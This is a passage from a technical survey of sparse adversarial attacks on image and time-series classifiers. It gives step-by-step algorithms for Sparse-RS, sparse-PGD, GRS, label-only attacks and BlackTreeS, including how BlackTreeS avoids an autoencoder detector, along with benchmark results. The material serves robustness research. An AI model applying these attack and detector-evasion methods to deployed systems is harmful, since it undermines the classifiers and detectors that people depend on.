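Models for time series can spread a change in other ways. A recurrent network reads a window one time step at a time and keeps a running state, which it updates with each reading. In the simplest linear version, the state $h_t$ after reading $x_t$ is

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + w\,x_t.$$

Changing one reading by $\delta$ shifts the state by $w\delta$ at once and by $a^s w \delta$ after $s$ more steps. If $a$ is 0.5, only 0.1% of the shift remains after ten steps. If $a$ is 0.99, 90% remains. The shift affects everything the network computes from the state during that time, so changing one reading can change a whole forecast.

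The LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, uses learned gates to control how much of its memory it keeps from one step to the next. When a gate stays almost fully open, an early reading can affect the output much later. Goodfellow and colleagues note that LSTMs are designed to behave very linearly so that they are easier to train. The simple formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of small changes, but a large change can also alter the gates.

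Transformers use attention, which connects time steps directly. For each output position, the model gives every time step a score $s_j$ and computes a weighted average of the information $v_j$ from all of them:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

An altered reading can change both its own information and its own weight. In a window of 96 time steps with equal scores, each step has a weight of about 1%. If the alteration raises one step's score by 5, that step's weight becomes

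$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 95} \approx 0.61,$$

which leaves 39% for the other 95 steps together. The same step can receive a high weight at many output positions, so its effect isn't confined to nearby times. How far an attacker can really raise the score depends on the trained weights and on the range of readings that the sensor can report.

### Adversarial training and sparsity

If concentrated sensitivity makes sparse attacks easy, training that spreads the sensitivity should make them harder. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them, can have this effect. Duhme and colleagues tested it on nine convolutional and transformer networks and four image datasets. They limited the size of the attacks using $\ell_p$ norms, a family of measures that runs from L1 at $p = 1$ to L2 at $p = 2$. For each network, they increased the attack's strength until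 accuracy fell to a third of its normal level.

Attacks on the adversarially trained networks generally changed a larger share of the pixels. On transformers, attacks with $p$ near 1 already changed a large share of the pixels before adversarial training, and almost the whole image afterwards. But these attacks had no limit on the number of pixels, so they may have changed more than necessary. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks were also stronger, because it took more to lower the networks' accuracy by the same proportion. Once a pixel reaches black or white, it can't be pushed further, so a stronger attack has to change other pixels.

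By contrast, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows that training against L-infinity attacks favours gradients with few large entries. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks, in the limit of unlimited data and neurons and vanishingly small attacks, and experiments on larger networks agree. Goodfellow and colleagues had also seen a network's weights become more localized after training with the fast gradient sign method. Such concentration can even help against dense attacks. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), classifiers whose features each drew on few inputs withstood L-infinity attacks better than classifiers with dense features.

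The conflict may come from the attacks used in training. In the theory of Lunk and colleagues, adversarial training penalizes the size of the gradient, and the kind of attack determines how that size is measured. For L-infinity attacks, it is the sum of the absolute entries, which is 3.4 for both linear models at the start of this section. For L1 attacks, it is the largest absolute entry, which is 3 for the concentrated model and 0.85 for the even one. For L2 attacks, it is the L2 norm, which is 3.01 for the concentrated model and 1.70 for the even one. Duhme and colleagues trained their networks on attacks with $p$ between 1 and 2, so all of their training penalized concentrated sensitivity. Training against L-infinity attacks doesn't favor an even spread in this way, and a model that resists dense attacks may still depend heavily on a few values.

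## How later attacks choose the pixels and their values

The one-pixel attack searches for one position and one colour. An attacker with a budget of 5, 20 or 50 pixels has to choose a set of pixels and a new colour for each. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every attack of this kind as a local search. At each step, the attack proposes a change to the current set of altered pixels and their values, then accepts or rejects it. Attacks differ in how they propose changes and which ones they accept.

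### Early attacks that rely on the gradient

JSMA, from 2016, computes a saliency map, which scores each input value by how much changing it would push the output towards the target class. It changes the highest-scoring values, recomputes the map and repeats, keeping all earlier changes.

SparseFool approximates the decision boundary near the image by a flat surface and looks for the smallest change, measured by L1 size, that crosses it. With a flat boundary, this change is sparse. In the earlier linear model with weights 0.2, 0.1, 3 and 0.1, the smallest change that removes the margin alters only the third value, unless that value reaches the end of its range. SparseFool doesn't limit the number of changes, and *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports that it becomes much weaker when its result must stay within a fixed limit.

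PGD0, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, works within a budget of $k$ pixels. It takes a gradient step on the whole image, then projects the result back within the budget by keeping the $k$ pixels with the largest changes and restoring the rest. Zhong and Liu found that PGD0 often gets stuck on a poor set of pixels.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the L0 count with a smooth formula that gradient descent can reduce:

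$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in value $i$. An unchanged value adds 0 to the sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The attack also resets every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold while the model is wrong, to remove more changes, and lowers it while the model is right. In tests on 18 models, σ-zero beat 11 earlier attacks. It looks for the smallest number of changed colour values, however, so it isn't designed for a fixed budget of pixels.

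### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Sparse-RS, the attack by Croce and colleagues, needs only the model's scores. It works as follows:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and set each of their colour values to either 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Restore some of the changed pixels, chosen at random, and change the same number of other pixels in the same way as in step 1.
3. Query the model and calculate the margin. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
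4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin falls below zero or the queries run out, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

Using only extreme values leaves eight possible colours per pixel instead of about 16.8 million. Croce and colleagues reasoned that larger changes should also succeed sooner.

A calculation in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows why such a blind search can work. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, that each lowers the margin by the same amount, and that an attacker who can change 20 pixels needs ten helpful ones. A random swap first brings in a helpful pixel with probability 50/1,004, so finding one takes about 20 steps. The tenth takes about 45, because the swap must add one of the 41 remaining helpful pixels without dropping one of the nine already found. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps. If the search kept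 every swap, ten helpful pixels would be in the set together at most about once in 70 million steps.

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet images of 50,176 pixels, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives each network's error rate under attack, which includes images that the network misclassified even without the attack.

| Attack | Access | Budget | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
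| JSMA variant | Gradients | 50 pixels | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD0 | Gradients | 50 pixels | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 50 pixels | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| SparseFool | Gradients | 50 colour values | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 50 colour values | 92.8% | 88.8% |

The attack therefore outperformed gradient-based attacks without using gradients itself. By changing 150 pixels, it fooled VGG-16 on every image that the network had classified correctly, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

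Sparse-RS also showed that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of some models. ABS and Binary ABS are digit classifiers designed to resist many kinds of attack. The older Pointwise attack had raised their error rates to only 31% and 23% by changing 12 pixels. Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51% by changing the same number of pixels, although in a test on only 100 images.

### Sparse-PGD: a ranking of pixels that gradients can adjust

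Zhong and Liu returned to gradients with sparse-PGD. Choosing a pixel is a yes-or-no decision, which a gradient can't adjust gradually, so they gave every pixel a score that can change smoothly. The attack changes the pixels with the highest scores:

1. Give every pixel a random colour change and a random score.
2. Apply the colour changes of the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient of its loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is.
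4. Move the colour changes by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss, keeping every colour valid.
5. Use the gradient to raise the scores of pixels whose colour changes should increase the loss, and lower the others.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds. If the chosen set stays the same for three rounds, draw new random scores.

The attack has two versions, which differ in step 4. The projected version adjusts the colours of only the chosen pixels, which refines the current set. The unprojected version adjusts all the colours, so a pixel that enters the set later already has a useful colour. Both versions accept every step, even one that makes the model more confident in the right answer.

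Sparse-PGD usually needs fewer steps than Sparse-RS, and its advantage is greater on large images, where blind search has more pixels to try. When Zhong and Liu timed the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two versions of sparse-PGD took 42 and 45 minutes, Sparse-RS took 59 and PGD0 took 750.

Neither method is always stronger. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, with a budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced the robust accuracy of an ImageNet network called XCiT to 40.3%, while the better version of sparse-PGD reduced it to 30.5%. On one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20, Sparse-RS was stronger, leaving 5.8% robust accuracy compared with 8.7% for sparse-PGD. Sparse-PGD does badly under gradient masking, where a model has weak points but its gradients don't lead to them.

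Zhong and Liu therefore combined the attacks into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, then projected sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 steps and only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. The ensemble became the standard test of robustness to sparse attacks, but it requires a lot of computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, an image that none of the attacks breaks requires the equivalent of up to 70,000 forward passes.

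### Why a full pixel change breaks the prediction

As noted earlier, the gradient's prediction for one changed pixel can be off by up to $\lambda C/2$. This limit comes from adding up the errors along the way. If the slope changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, then after a fraction $t$ of a change $v$ it can be off by $\lambda t \|v\|$, where $\|v\|$ is the L2 size of the change. The total error is at most

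$$\int_0^1 \lambda t\,\|v\|^2\,dt = \frac{\lambda \|v\|^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}.$$

The last step holds because each of the pixel's $C$ colour values can move by at most 1. The predicted effect grows in proportion to the distance moved, but the possible error grows with the square of that distance. A dense attack typically moves a colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Moving it across the whole range, about 32 times as far, multiplies the predicted effect by about 32 and the possible error by about 1,000.

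*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the gradient's error on images that an attack had not yet broken. It compared the predicted and true effects of changing each unchanged pixel. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The gradient could be most misleading for the pixels it ranked highest. On one ImageNet network, it predicted that changing a pixel in the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the changes raised it by 0.020.

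### GRS: the gradient proposes and the true margin decides

The researchers used these measurements to build an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS). It swaps pixels and checks each swap as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to decide which swaps to try.

The add score of an unchanged pixel $i$ is the fall in the margin that the gradient predicts if the pixel takes its best extreme colour:

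$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\bigl(-g_{ic}(1 - x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\bigr).$$

Here $x_{ic}$ is the pixel's original value in colour $c$, and $g_{ic}$ is the slope of the margin with respect to that value. Raising the value to 1 should lower the margin if the slope is negative, and reducing it to 0 should do so if the slope is positive. This choice needs only the sign of the slope, which is more reliable than its size.

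The drop score of a changed pixel $j$ estimates how much its change $v_j$ is currently lowering the margin:

$$\kappa_j = -\sum_c g_{jc}\,v_{jc}.$$

Pixels with low drop scores are the best ones to restore.

GRS draws pixels at random, favoring those with better scores. It rescales each kind of score to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then draws pixels with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the rescaled score (with its sign reversed for drops). A lower temperature $T$ makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. For adding pixels, $T$ is 4, so a pixel one standard deviation better than another is 1.28 times as likely to be added. For dropping pixels, $T$ is 1, so such a pixel is 2.72 times as likely to be dropped.

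The drop ranking is more reliable than the add ranking. On four ImageNet networks trained against dense attacks, its correlation with the true effects was 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for the add ranking. When the researchers also set the add temperature to 1, robust accuracy rose from 7.4% to 13.0% on one of these networks and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another, because the attack kept proposing the same few misleading pixels.

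A tabu list also prevents such repetition. After a failed swap, GRS doesn't propose the same pixels again until it has accepted another swap. If it runs out of pixels to propose, it clears the list early.

In a made-up example, a greyscale image has four pixels, of which the attack may change at most two, and it has already changed pixels A and B. The margin is 0.40.

| Pixel | Original | Now | Slope | Score | If the swap includes it |
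|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.20 | Drop score 0.14 | Restore to 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Drop score 0.08 | Restore to 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.60 | Add score 0.36 | Raise to 1.00 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Add score 0.45 | Lower to 0.00 |

GRS picks D as the pixel to add with a probability of 62% and B as the pixel to drop with a probability of 88%. Suppose it draws both. The gradient predicts a new margin of

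$$0.40 + 0.08 - 0.45 = 0.03.$$

GRS makes the swap and runs the model, which gives a true margin of 0.47. The margin has risen, so GRS undoes the swap and puts B and D on the tabu list. Only A and C are left to propose. The predicted margin for that swap is 0.40 + 0.14 − 0.36 = 0.18, and the model gives 0.22. The prediction is again too low, but the margin has fallen from 0.40, so GRS keeps the swap, clears the tabu list and continues with the new gradient. An attack that accepted every step would have kept the first swap and continued from a margin of 0.47.

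In a full attack, GRS starts from $k$ random pixels with random values. It at first swaps up to 80% of them at once, then fewer as the search continues. While the margin is 0.5 or more, GRS uses the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but it still evaluates each swap by the margin.

### How few pixels are enough

The researchers tested GRS on 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 images per network and 1,000 ImageNet images, none of which they had used to choose its settings. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Rows that cover several networks show the range.

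| Networks | Budget | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five trained against L-infinity attacks | 20 | 8.7–10.0% | 5.8–16.3% | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, four trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8–15.4% | 10.9–18.2% | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% |
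| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, four trained against L-infinity attacks | 50 | 5.3–30.5% | 6.5–40.3% | 4.2–28.4% | 4.0–26.4% |

The standard networks fail on nearly every image when an attack changes five pixels in CIFAR-10 (0.5% of the image) or 50 pixels in ImageNet (0.1%). In Hyperparticle's tests, changing five pixels with differential evolution fooled the more accurate networks on 63% to 79% of images. Those were different networks, but differential evolution's weaker search probably explains much of the gap.

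Training against dense attacks helps, although the networks in the third and fourth rows still have low accuracy at 20 pixels. The next table shows the accuracy of two of the networks as the pixel budget grows. Their figures for 5, 10 and 30 pixels come from an early variant of GRS that performs about as well as GRS itself on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 network | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
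|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 45.2% | 22.5% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 59.6% | 32.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

An attacker needs to change about four times as many pixels to bring these two networks down to the level of the standard one. That is an improvement, but 20 pixels are still only 2% of the image.

XCiT, a vision transformer, has the highest figures in the ImageNet row. It kept 26.4% robust accuracy against GRS, while the three convolutional networks trained against L-infinity attacks kept 4.0% to 7.7%. On CIFAR-10, it was also the hardest to attack of the five networks trained against L-infinity attacks, but by a smaller margin. This is some evidence that transformers resist sparse attacks better, but it comes from one design, and XCiT's training may have differed in other ways.

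Older attacks would have made several of these networks look much safer. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks, σ-zero left 19% to 37% robust accuracy and PGD0 left 15% to 30%. The comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage because it minimizes the number of changed colour values, whether or not they are in the same pixel. *GreedyPixel* (2025) introduced an attack that sets pixels one at a time in a fixed order, and it left 48% to 69%. This attack never replaces a poor choice, and the researchers had to shorten its list of pixels to fit the budget. The tests didn't include BruSLeAttack, a score-based method that *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls the strongest of its kind.

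### Which parts of GRS matter

The researchers removed one part of GRS at a time, and removing the check of each swap against the true margin had by far the largest effect. Without it, GRS accepted every swap, and robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points on five CIFAR-10 networks and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. On the standard ImageNet network, it rose from 3.3% to 27.3%. Sparse-RS already makes this check, which explains how it could beat attacks with more information.

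The gradient contributes less. In the early variant of GRS, setting new pixels to random extremes instead of following the gradient's sign weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Choosing pixels uniformly weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and the difference was statistically significant on only three of the five networks. Using no gradient at all weakened it more, and on one network trained against L2 attacks, robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 12.2%. Removing the tabu list weakened the attack by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the three convolutional ImageNet networks trained against dense attacks, but made little difference on most other networks.

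GRS runs one forward and one backward pass per step, so 10,000 steps take as much computation as 30,000 forward passes, compared with up to 70,000 for sparse-AutoAttack. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack took 527 to 699 seconds. The timing test ran all three attacks on every image, but sparse-AutoAttack normally skips images it has already broken, so the saving in practice should be smaller.

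The main comparison covers 18 combinations of network and budget, including two networks trained against sparse attacks. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight of them. It was significantly weaker on one, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, where it left robust accuracy at 6.4%, compared with 4.7% for the ensemble. Running GRS for 23,000 steps, which takes about as much computation as the full ensemble, lowered robust accuracy only to 5.6%. The ensemble was also stronger on the standard ImageNet network with 100 pixels, by 0.3% to 0.9%. With 50 pixels on that network, it was significantly stronger than one of three GRS runs with different random starts.

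Even the better of the two attacks misses some images that the other fools. When five pixels could be changed on the standard CIFAR-10 network, 5.0% of images survived both attacks, fewer than survived either one alone. On XCiT with 50 pixels, using both lowered robust accuracy from 26.4% to 23.4%. The true figures could be even lower.

### Attacks without scores or gradients

GRS needs gradients, and Sparse-RS needs scores. An attacker who has neither can still create the altered images on a substitute model and use them against the target. Zhong and Liu tried this with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, using VGG-11 as the substitute and ResNet-18 as the target. The projected version of sparse-PGD succeeded on 43.9% of images and Sparse-RS on 28.4%. Even on VGG-11 itself, both attacks succeeded on little more than half of the images, so the change of model doesn't fully explain the low rates.

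The attacker can also use the predicted class alone, but the class gives almost no guidance to a search that starts from the original image. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as a picture of the target class, and restore the original values in stages. They keep a restoration only if the model still outputs a class the attacker wants. The number of changed values never rises, and the image gradually comes to look like the original.

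*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes SparseEvo, an evolutionary search for a smaller set of altered pixels. Each candidate is a mask that records which pixels stay altered, and the attack combines masks to produce new candidates. The Pointwise attack greedily tests restoring altered values to their originals. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores values in groups, which get smaller as fewer values remain altered. A typical group has seven values when all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are altered, and one value when 500 or fewer are. A small network learns during the attack which groups to try first and how large to make them.

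Zhou and colleagues compared the three attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. The table shows their results, converted to the median number of colour values that still differed from the original image when the queries ran out.

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 500 | 18 | 66 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 1,000 | 1,298 | 65 | 267 |
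| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 2,000 | 687 | 56 | 26 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 5,000 | about 240 | about 350 | about 60 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 20,000 | about 98,800 | about 1,050 | about 510 |

An attacker who sees only labels can make an ImageNet network misclassify an image by changing about 60 of its 150,528 input values, which lie in at most 60 pixels. σ-zero, which uses gradients, needed to change about 15 values on the same network. Making the network predict a chosen class is much harder, and SparseEvo was the better choice on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had only 1,000 queries. Testing every value in an ImageNet image once, one at a time, would take 150,528 queries, which helps explain why Pointwise made so little progress there.

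The learning in RLGPA seems to matter less than how it forms groups. On CIFAR-10, the full method left a median of 24.5 changed values, and replacing the learning with a fixed rule that tried groups with a good record first left 25.5. Keeping the same groups throughout the attack, instead of forming new ones as the set shrank, left 128.

A vision transformer was again harder to attack than a convolutional network. With 5,000 queries and at most 0.1% of the values changed, RLGPA made ResNet-50 misclassify 89.0% of the ImageNet images and the transformer misclassify 63.0%.

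## Changing a few time steps to mislead a time-series classifier

A time-series classifier gives one label to a whole recording, such as the type of heart rhythm in an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the gesture captured by a motion sensor. Recordings often contain far fewer values than images. Each recording in UWave, a widely used gesture dataset, has 315 time steps and three channels, or 945 values. That is less than a third as many as in a small CIFAR-10 image. An attacker therefore has fewer positions to search, but also fewer that might have an unusually large effect on the label.

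Neighbouring readings also depend strongly on one another. In an ECG sampled 300 times a second, each voltage is usually close to the one before it, so a value normal at one point in the trace may be implausible at another. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) list correlation over time, smoothness and physical plausibility among the properties that a time-series attack must preserve.

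People usually view a time series as a line graph, where a single altered value appears as a spike. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel of an ImageNet photograph and one point of an ECG by 37.72% each. The change was hard to see in the photograph but obvious in the ECG. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) took two lists of numbers that differed by 0.1 in a few places, on a scale from −1 to 1, and drew them as both grey-scale images and curves. The differences stood out much more in the curves.

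### How large a change escapes a detector

BlackTreeS is an attack for someone who can see a model's scores but not its gradients, and who must also evade a detector. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it against an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary recordings. It rebuilds unfamiliar recordings badly, so the detector flags any recording with a large reconstruction error. On the UWave dataset, a change needed an L2 size below 0.08 to avoid detection.

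Suppose the attacker spreads an L2 size of $r$ equally over $s$ values. If each value moves by $a$, then

$$\sqrt{s\,a^2} = r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{r}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

The table compares this formula with the averages that Ding and colleagues give for $r = 0.08$.

| Values changed | $r/\sqrt{s}$ | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| All 945 | 0.0026 | below 0.0001 |
| One in 50 (about 19) | 0.018 | 0.005 |
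| One | 0.08 | – |

The paper's averages are too small. They apparently come from dividing $r$ by the number of values instead of by the square root of that number, since 0.08 / 945 is about 0.00008. This also exaggerates the benefit of a sparse attack, because changing one value in 50 allows each change to be about seven times as large, not 50 times.

Larger individual changes don't by themselves make an attack stronger. In a linear model, the greatest possible effect under an L2 limit of $r$ is $r$ times the L2 norm of the weights of the changed values, and leaving some values unchanged can't increase that norm. With the earlier weights of 0.2, 0.1, 3 and 0.1, changing only the third value reduces the greatest effect from $3.01r$ to $3r$. With four weights of 0.85, changing only one value halves it, from $1.70r$ to $0.85r$.

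Ding and colleagues acknowledge that an L2 penalty should in theory be enough to concentrate the changes on important positions. They argue for a sparse attack because a black-box attacker's gradient estimates are too inaccurate for this to happen in practice. When they added an L2 limit to an ordinary attack on UWave, its success rate fell from 48.7% to 18.5%.

### How BlackTreeS chooses time steps

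BlackTreeS is a targeted attack. For a recording $x$ and a target class $t$, it looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\; L(x+\delta,\,t) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_0 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the target class a high probability. The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each changed value, and $\varepsilon$, which was 0.3 in the main tests, caps the size of each change. The L0 count gives no useful gradient, so the attack adds positions in groups:

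1. Split the recording into four stretches of time. Add a small amount to every value in one stretch, query the model and record how much its output changes. Do the same for the other stretches.
2. Keep up to 20 of the most influential stretches, split each into four and test the new stretches in the same way. Repeat until every stretch is a single time step.
3. At each chosen time step, estimate the gradient for each channel separately.
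4. Use these gradients to move the values towards the target class.
5. Query the model. Stop if it outputs the target class, if no position has much influence, or if the attack has changed more than 100 positions. Otherwise, return to step 1.

On a UWave recording, the search tests 4, 16, 64 and then 80 stretches. Most of the last 80 are single time steps, and splitting the others takes at most 40 more queries. Estimating three gradients at each of 20 time steps takes another 60. One round therefore needs at most about 265 queries, compared with 945 to test every number separately. The saving is much greater for long recordings. The same search would find 20 time steps in a 9,000-step ECG with fewer than 400 queries.

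The search can miss positions whose effects cancel out. If raising one reading lowers the target's score and raising its neighbour increases it by the same amount, a test that raises both will show no effect. Ding and colleagues measured how accurately each method identified the 50 most influential positions. Testing whole stretches was 81% to 88% accurate on three models, while testing one position at a time was 92% to 96% accurate.

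Earlier black-box attacks estimate all the gradients jointly, by moving every input at once in random directions. Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $r(x) = x_1 \cdot x_2$. Its gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, so at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ the correct answer is $(1, 3)$. Suppose the attacker moves both inputs a tiny distance in the direction $(1, -1)$. The output changes at a rate of $x_2 - x_1 = -2$, and the estimate is

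$$-2 \times (1, -1) = (-2,\, 2).$$

The first entry has the wrong sign. Changing each input separately gives 1 and 3, as it should.

Ding and colleagues use this example to explain why joint estimates work badly on recurrent and attention networks, which multiply variables together. But the linear function $x_1 + 3x_2$ has the same gradient at this point and produces the same wrong estimate. For both functions, the direction $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$, and averaging the two estimates gives the correct gradient, $(1, 3)$. The example instead shows that joint estimates need many directions. Ding and colleagues allowed the joint methods 100 directions per estimate, which is few for 945 unknowns.

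Their measurements also suggest that poor gradient estimates aren't the whole explanation. Joint estimation identified influential positions with 75% to 76% accuracy on a recurrent, a convolutional and an attention network. But SPSA, an attack that uses such estimates, succeeded on 98.9% of recordings against the convolutional network and only 14.8% against the recurrent one.

### Results against five classifiers

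Ding and colleagues attacked five networks on UWave's 88 test recordings. LSTM and BiRNN are recurrent, CNN and TCN are convolutional, and DynamicConv represents attention networks. The table compares BlackTreeS with AutoZOOM, the strongest of the earlier black-box attacks, and with PGD, a dense white-box attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Each cell gives the success rate and then the share of altered recordings that the autoencoder detected.

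| Network | PGD | AutoZOOM | BlackTreeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 21.6% / 27.3% | 19.3% / 90.9% | 27.3% / 6.8% |
| BiRNN | 22.7% / 20.5% | 18.2% / 90.9% | 26.1% / 9.1% |
| CNN | 58.0% / 95.5% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 5.7% |
| TCN | 47.7% / 72.7% | 56.8% / 80.7% | 60.2% / 21.6% |
| DynamicConv | 58.0% / 83.0% | 67.1% / 96.6% | 73.9% / 28.4% |

On the LSTM, success rose from 19.3% (17 recordings) to 27.3% (24 recordings). With so few recordings, that gain could partly be chance. Detection fell from 90.9% (80 recordings) to 6.8% (6 recordings), a drop too large for chance to explain.

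The detection rates appear to cover all 88 recordings, including those on which the attack failed. Some failed attempts may have changed very little and so been hard to detect. This matters most for the LSTM, where nearly three-quarters of the attempts failed. The CNN results are easier to interpret because both black-box attacks succeeded on every recording. The autoencoder detected all the recordings altered by AutoZOOM but only five of those altered by BlackTreeS.

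PGD did worse than BlackTreeS on every network, which is surprising because PGD had exact gradients and could change every value. Ding and colleagues may not have run PGD at full strength. Their printed algorithm for BlackTreeS also caps each update but not the total change, which could have given their attack an advantage.

They then replaced the tree search with a random choice of the same number of positions. The table gives averages over the five networks.

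| Dataset | Time steps × channels | Classes | Success, searched | Success, random | Detected, searched | Detected, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | 315 × 3 | 8 | 57.5% | 27.5% | 14.3% | 49.8% |
| Climate | 200 × 1 | 3 | 70.3% | 50.3% | 21.0% | 55.0% |
| Eye | 200 × 14 | 2 | 93.8% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 53.5% |

Attacks at random positions were less effective, and the autoencoder detected them about 2.5 to 3.5 times as often. Hiding an attack therefore depends on which positions it changes as well as how many, perhaps because influential positions need smaller changes. Attacks succeeded most often on Eye, which has only two classes, so a targeted attack has only one possible target.

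The limit on changes in these tests was also fairly high. The tree search selects whole time steps, so a limit of 100 positions apparently lets it change nearly a third of a UWave recording and half of a Climate or Eye recording. The paper doesn't give the average number of positions the attack changed.

In the example that Ding and colleagues plot, the attack on the BiRNN changed the beginning and end of the recording, while the attacks on the CNN and DynamicConv changed the middle. This fits the fact that the BiRNN reads the recording in both directions. One reading finishes at the end and the other at the beginning, so changes there have the least time to fade from the network's state.

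### Other ways to choose positions

Some attacks look for a shapelet, a short segment whose shape best separates the classes. To score a candidate segment, a program finds its closest match in every recording and divides the recordings into those with a close match and those without. It picks the segment for which this division gives the most information about the class. *TSadv* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) is a black-box attack that uses shapelets and changes only part of the recording.

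*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SFAttack, a white-box attack that concentrates its changes on the shapelet. It also changes the rest of the recording at a tenth of the strength, so it isn't sparse by L0 count. It then removes the lowest quarter of the frequencies in the change. Across three datasets and three classifiers, SFAttack succeeded on an average of 83% of recordings, compared with 81% for PGD, and its changes were about 17% smaller in L2 size.

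Replacing SFAttack's shapelet with a random segment of the same length lowered its success rate on one ECG classifier only from 82.60% to 81.93%, although the L2 size of the change rose from 13.25 to 15.28. This suggests that the shapelet itself contributed little to the success rate. But the test is weak if the shapelet's length ratio of 0.5 means half the recording, because the random segment would then nearly always have overlapped the shapelet.

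*Attack based on data* (Ge and colleagues, 2023) uses statistics of the dataset to predict which points will be sensitive. This depends on different models sharing the same sensitive points. BlackTreeS avoids that assumption by testing each recording on the target model.

Another approach alters the timing of a recording instead of its values. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) attacked classifiers that read handwriting as a series of pen positions. Their attack estimates how strongly each time step supports the correct class, then deletes the most supportive point other than the endpoints and inserts a new point halfway between two neighbours where support is weakest. It repeats this until the predicted class changes or it reaches a limit.

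Some characters changed class after one deletion and one insertion, which together can change many more than two values. If the attack deletes point 10 and inserts a point after point 40, all the points between them move one place earlier. About 30 time steps then hold different values even though the drawn character looks almost the same, so the L0 count is a poor measure of such an edit.

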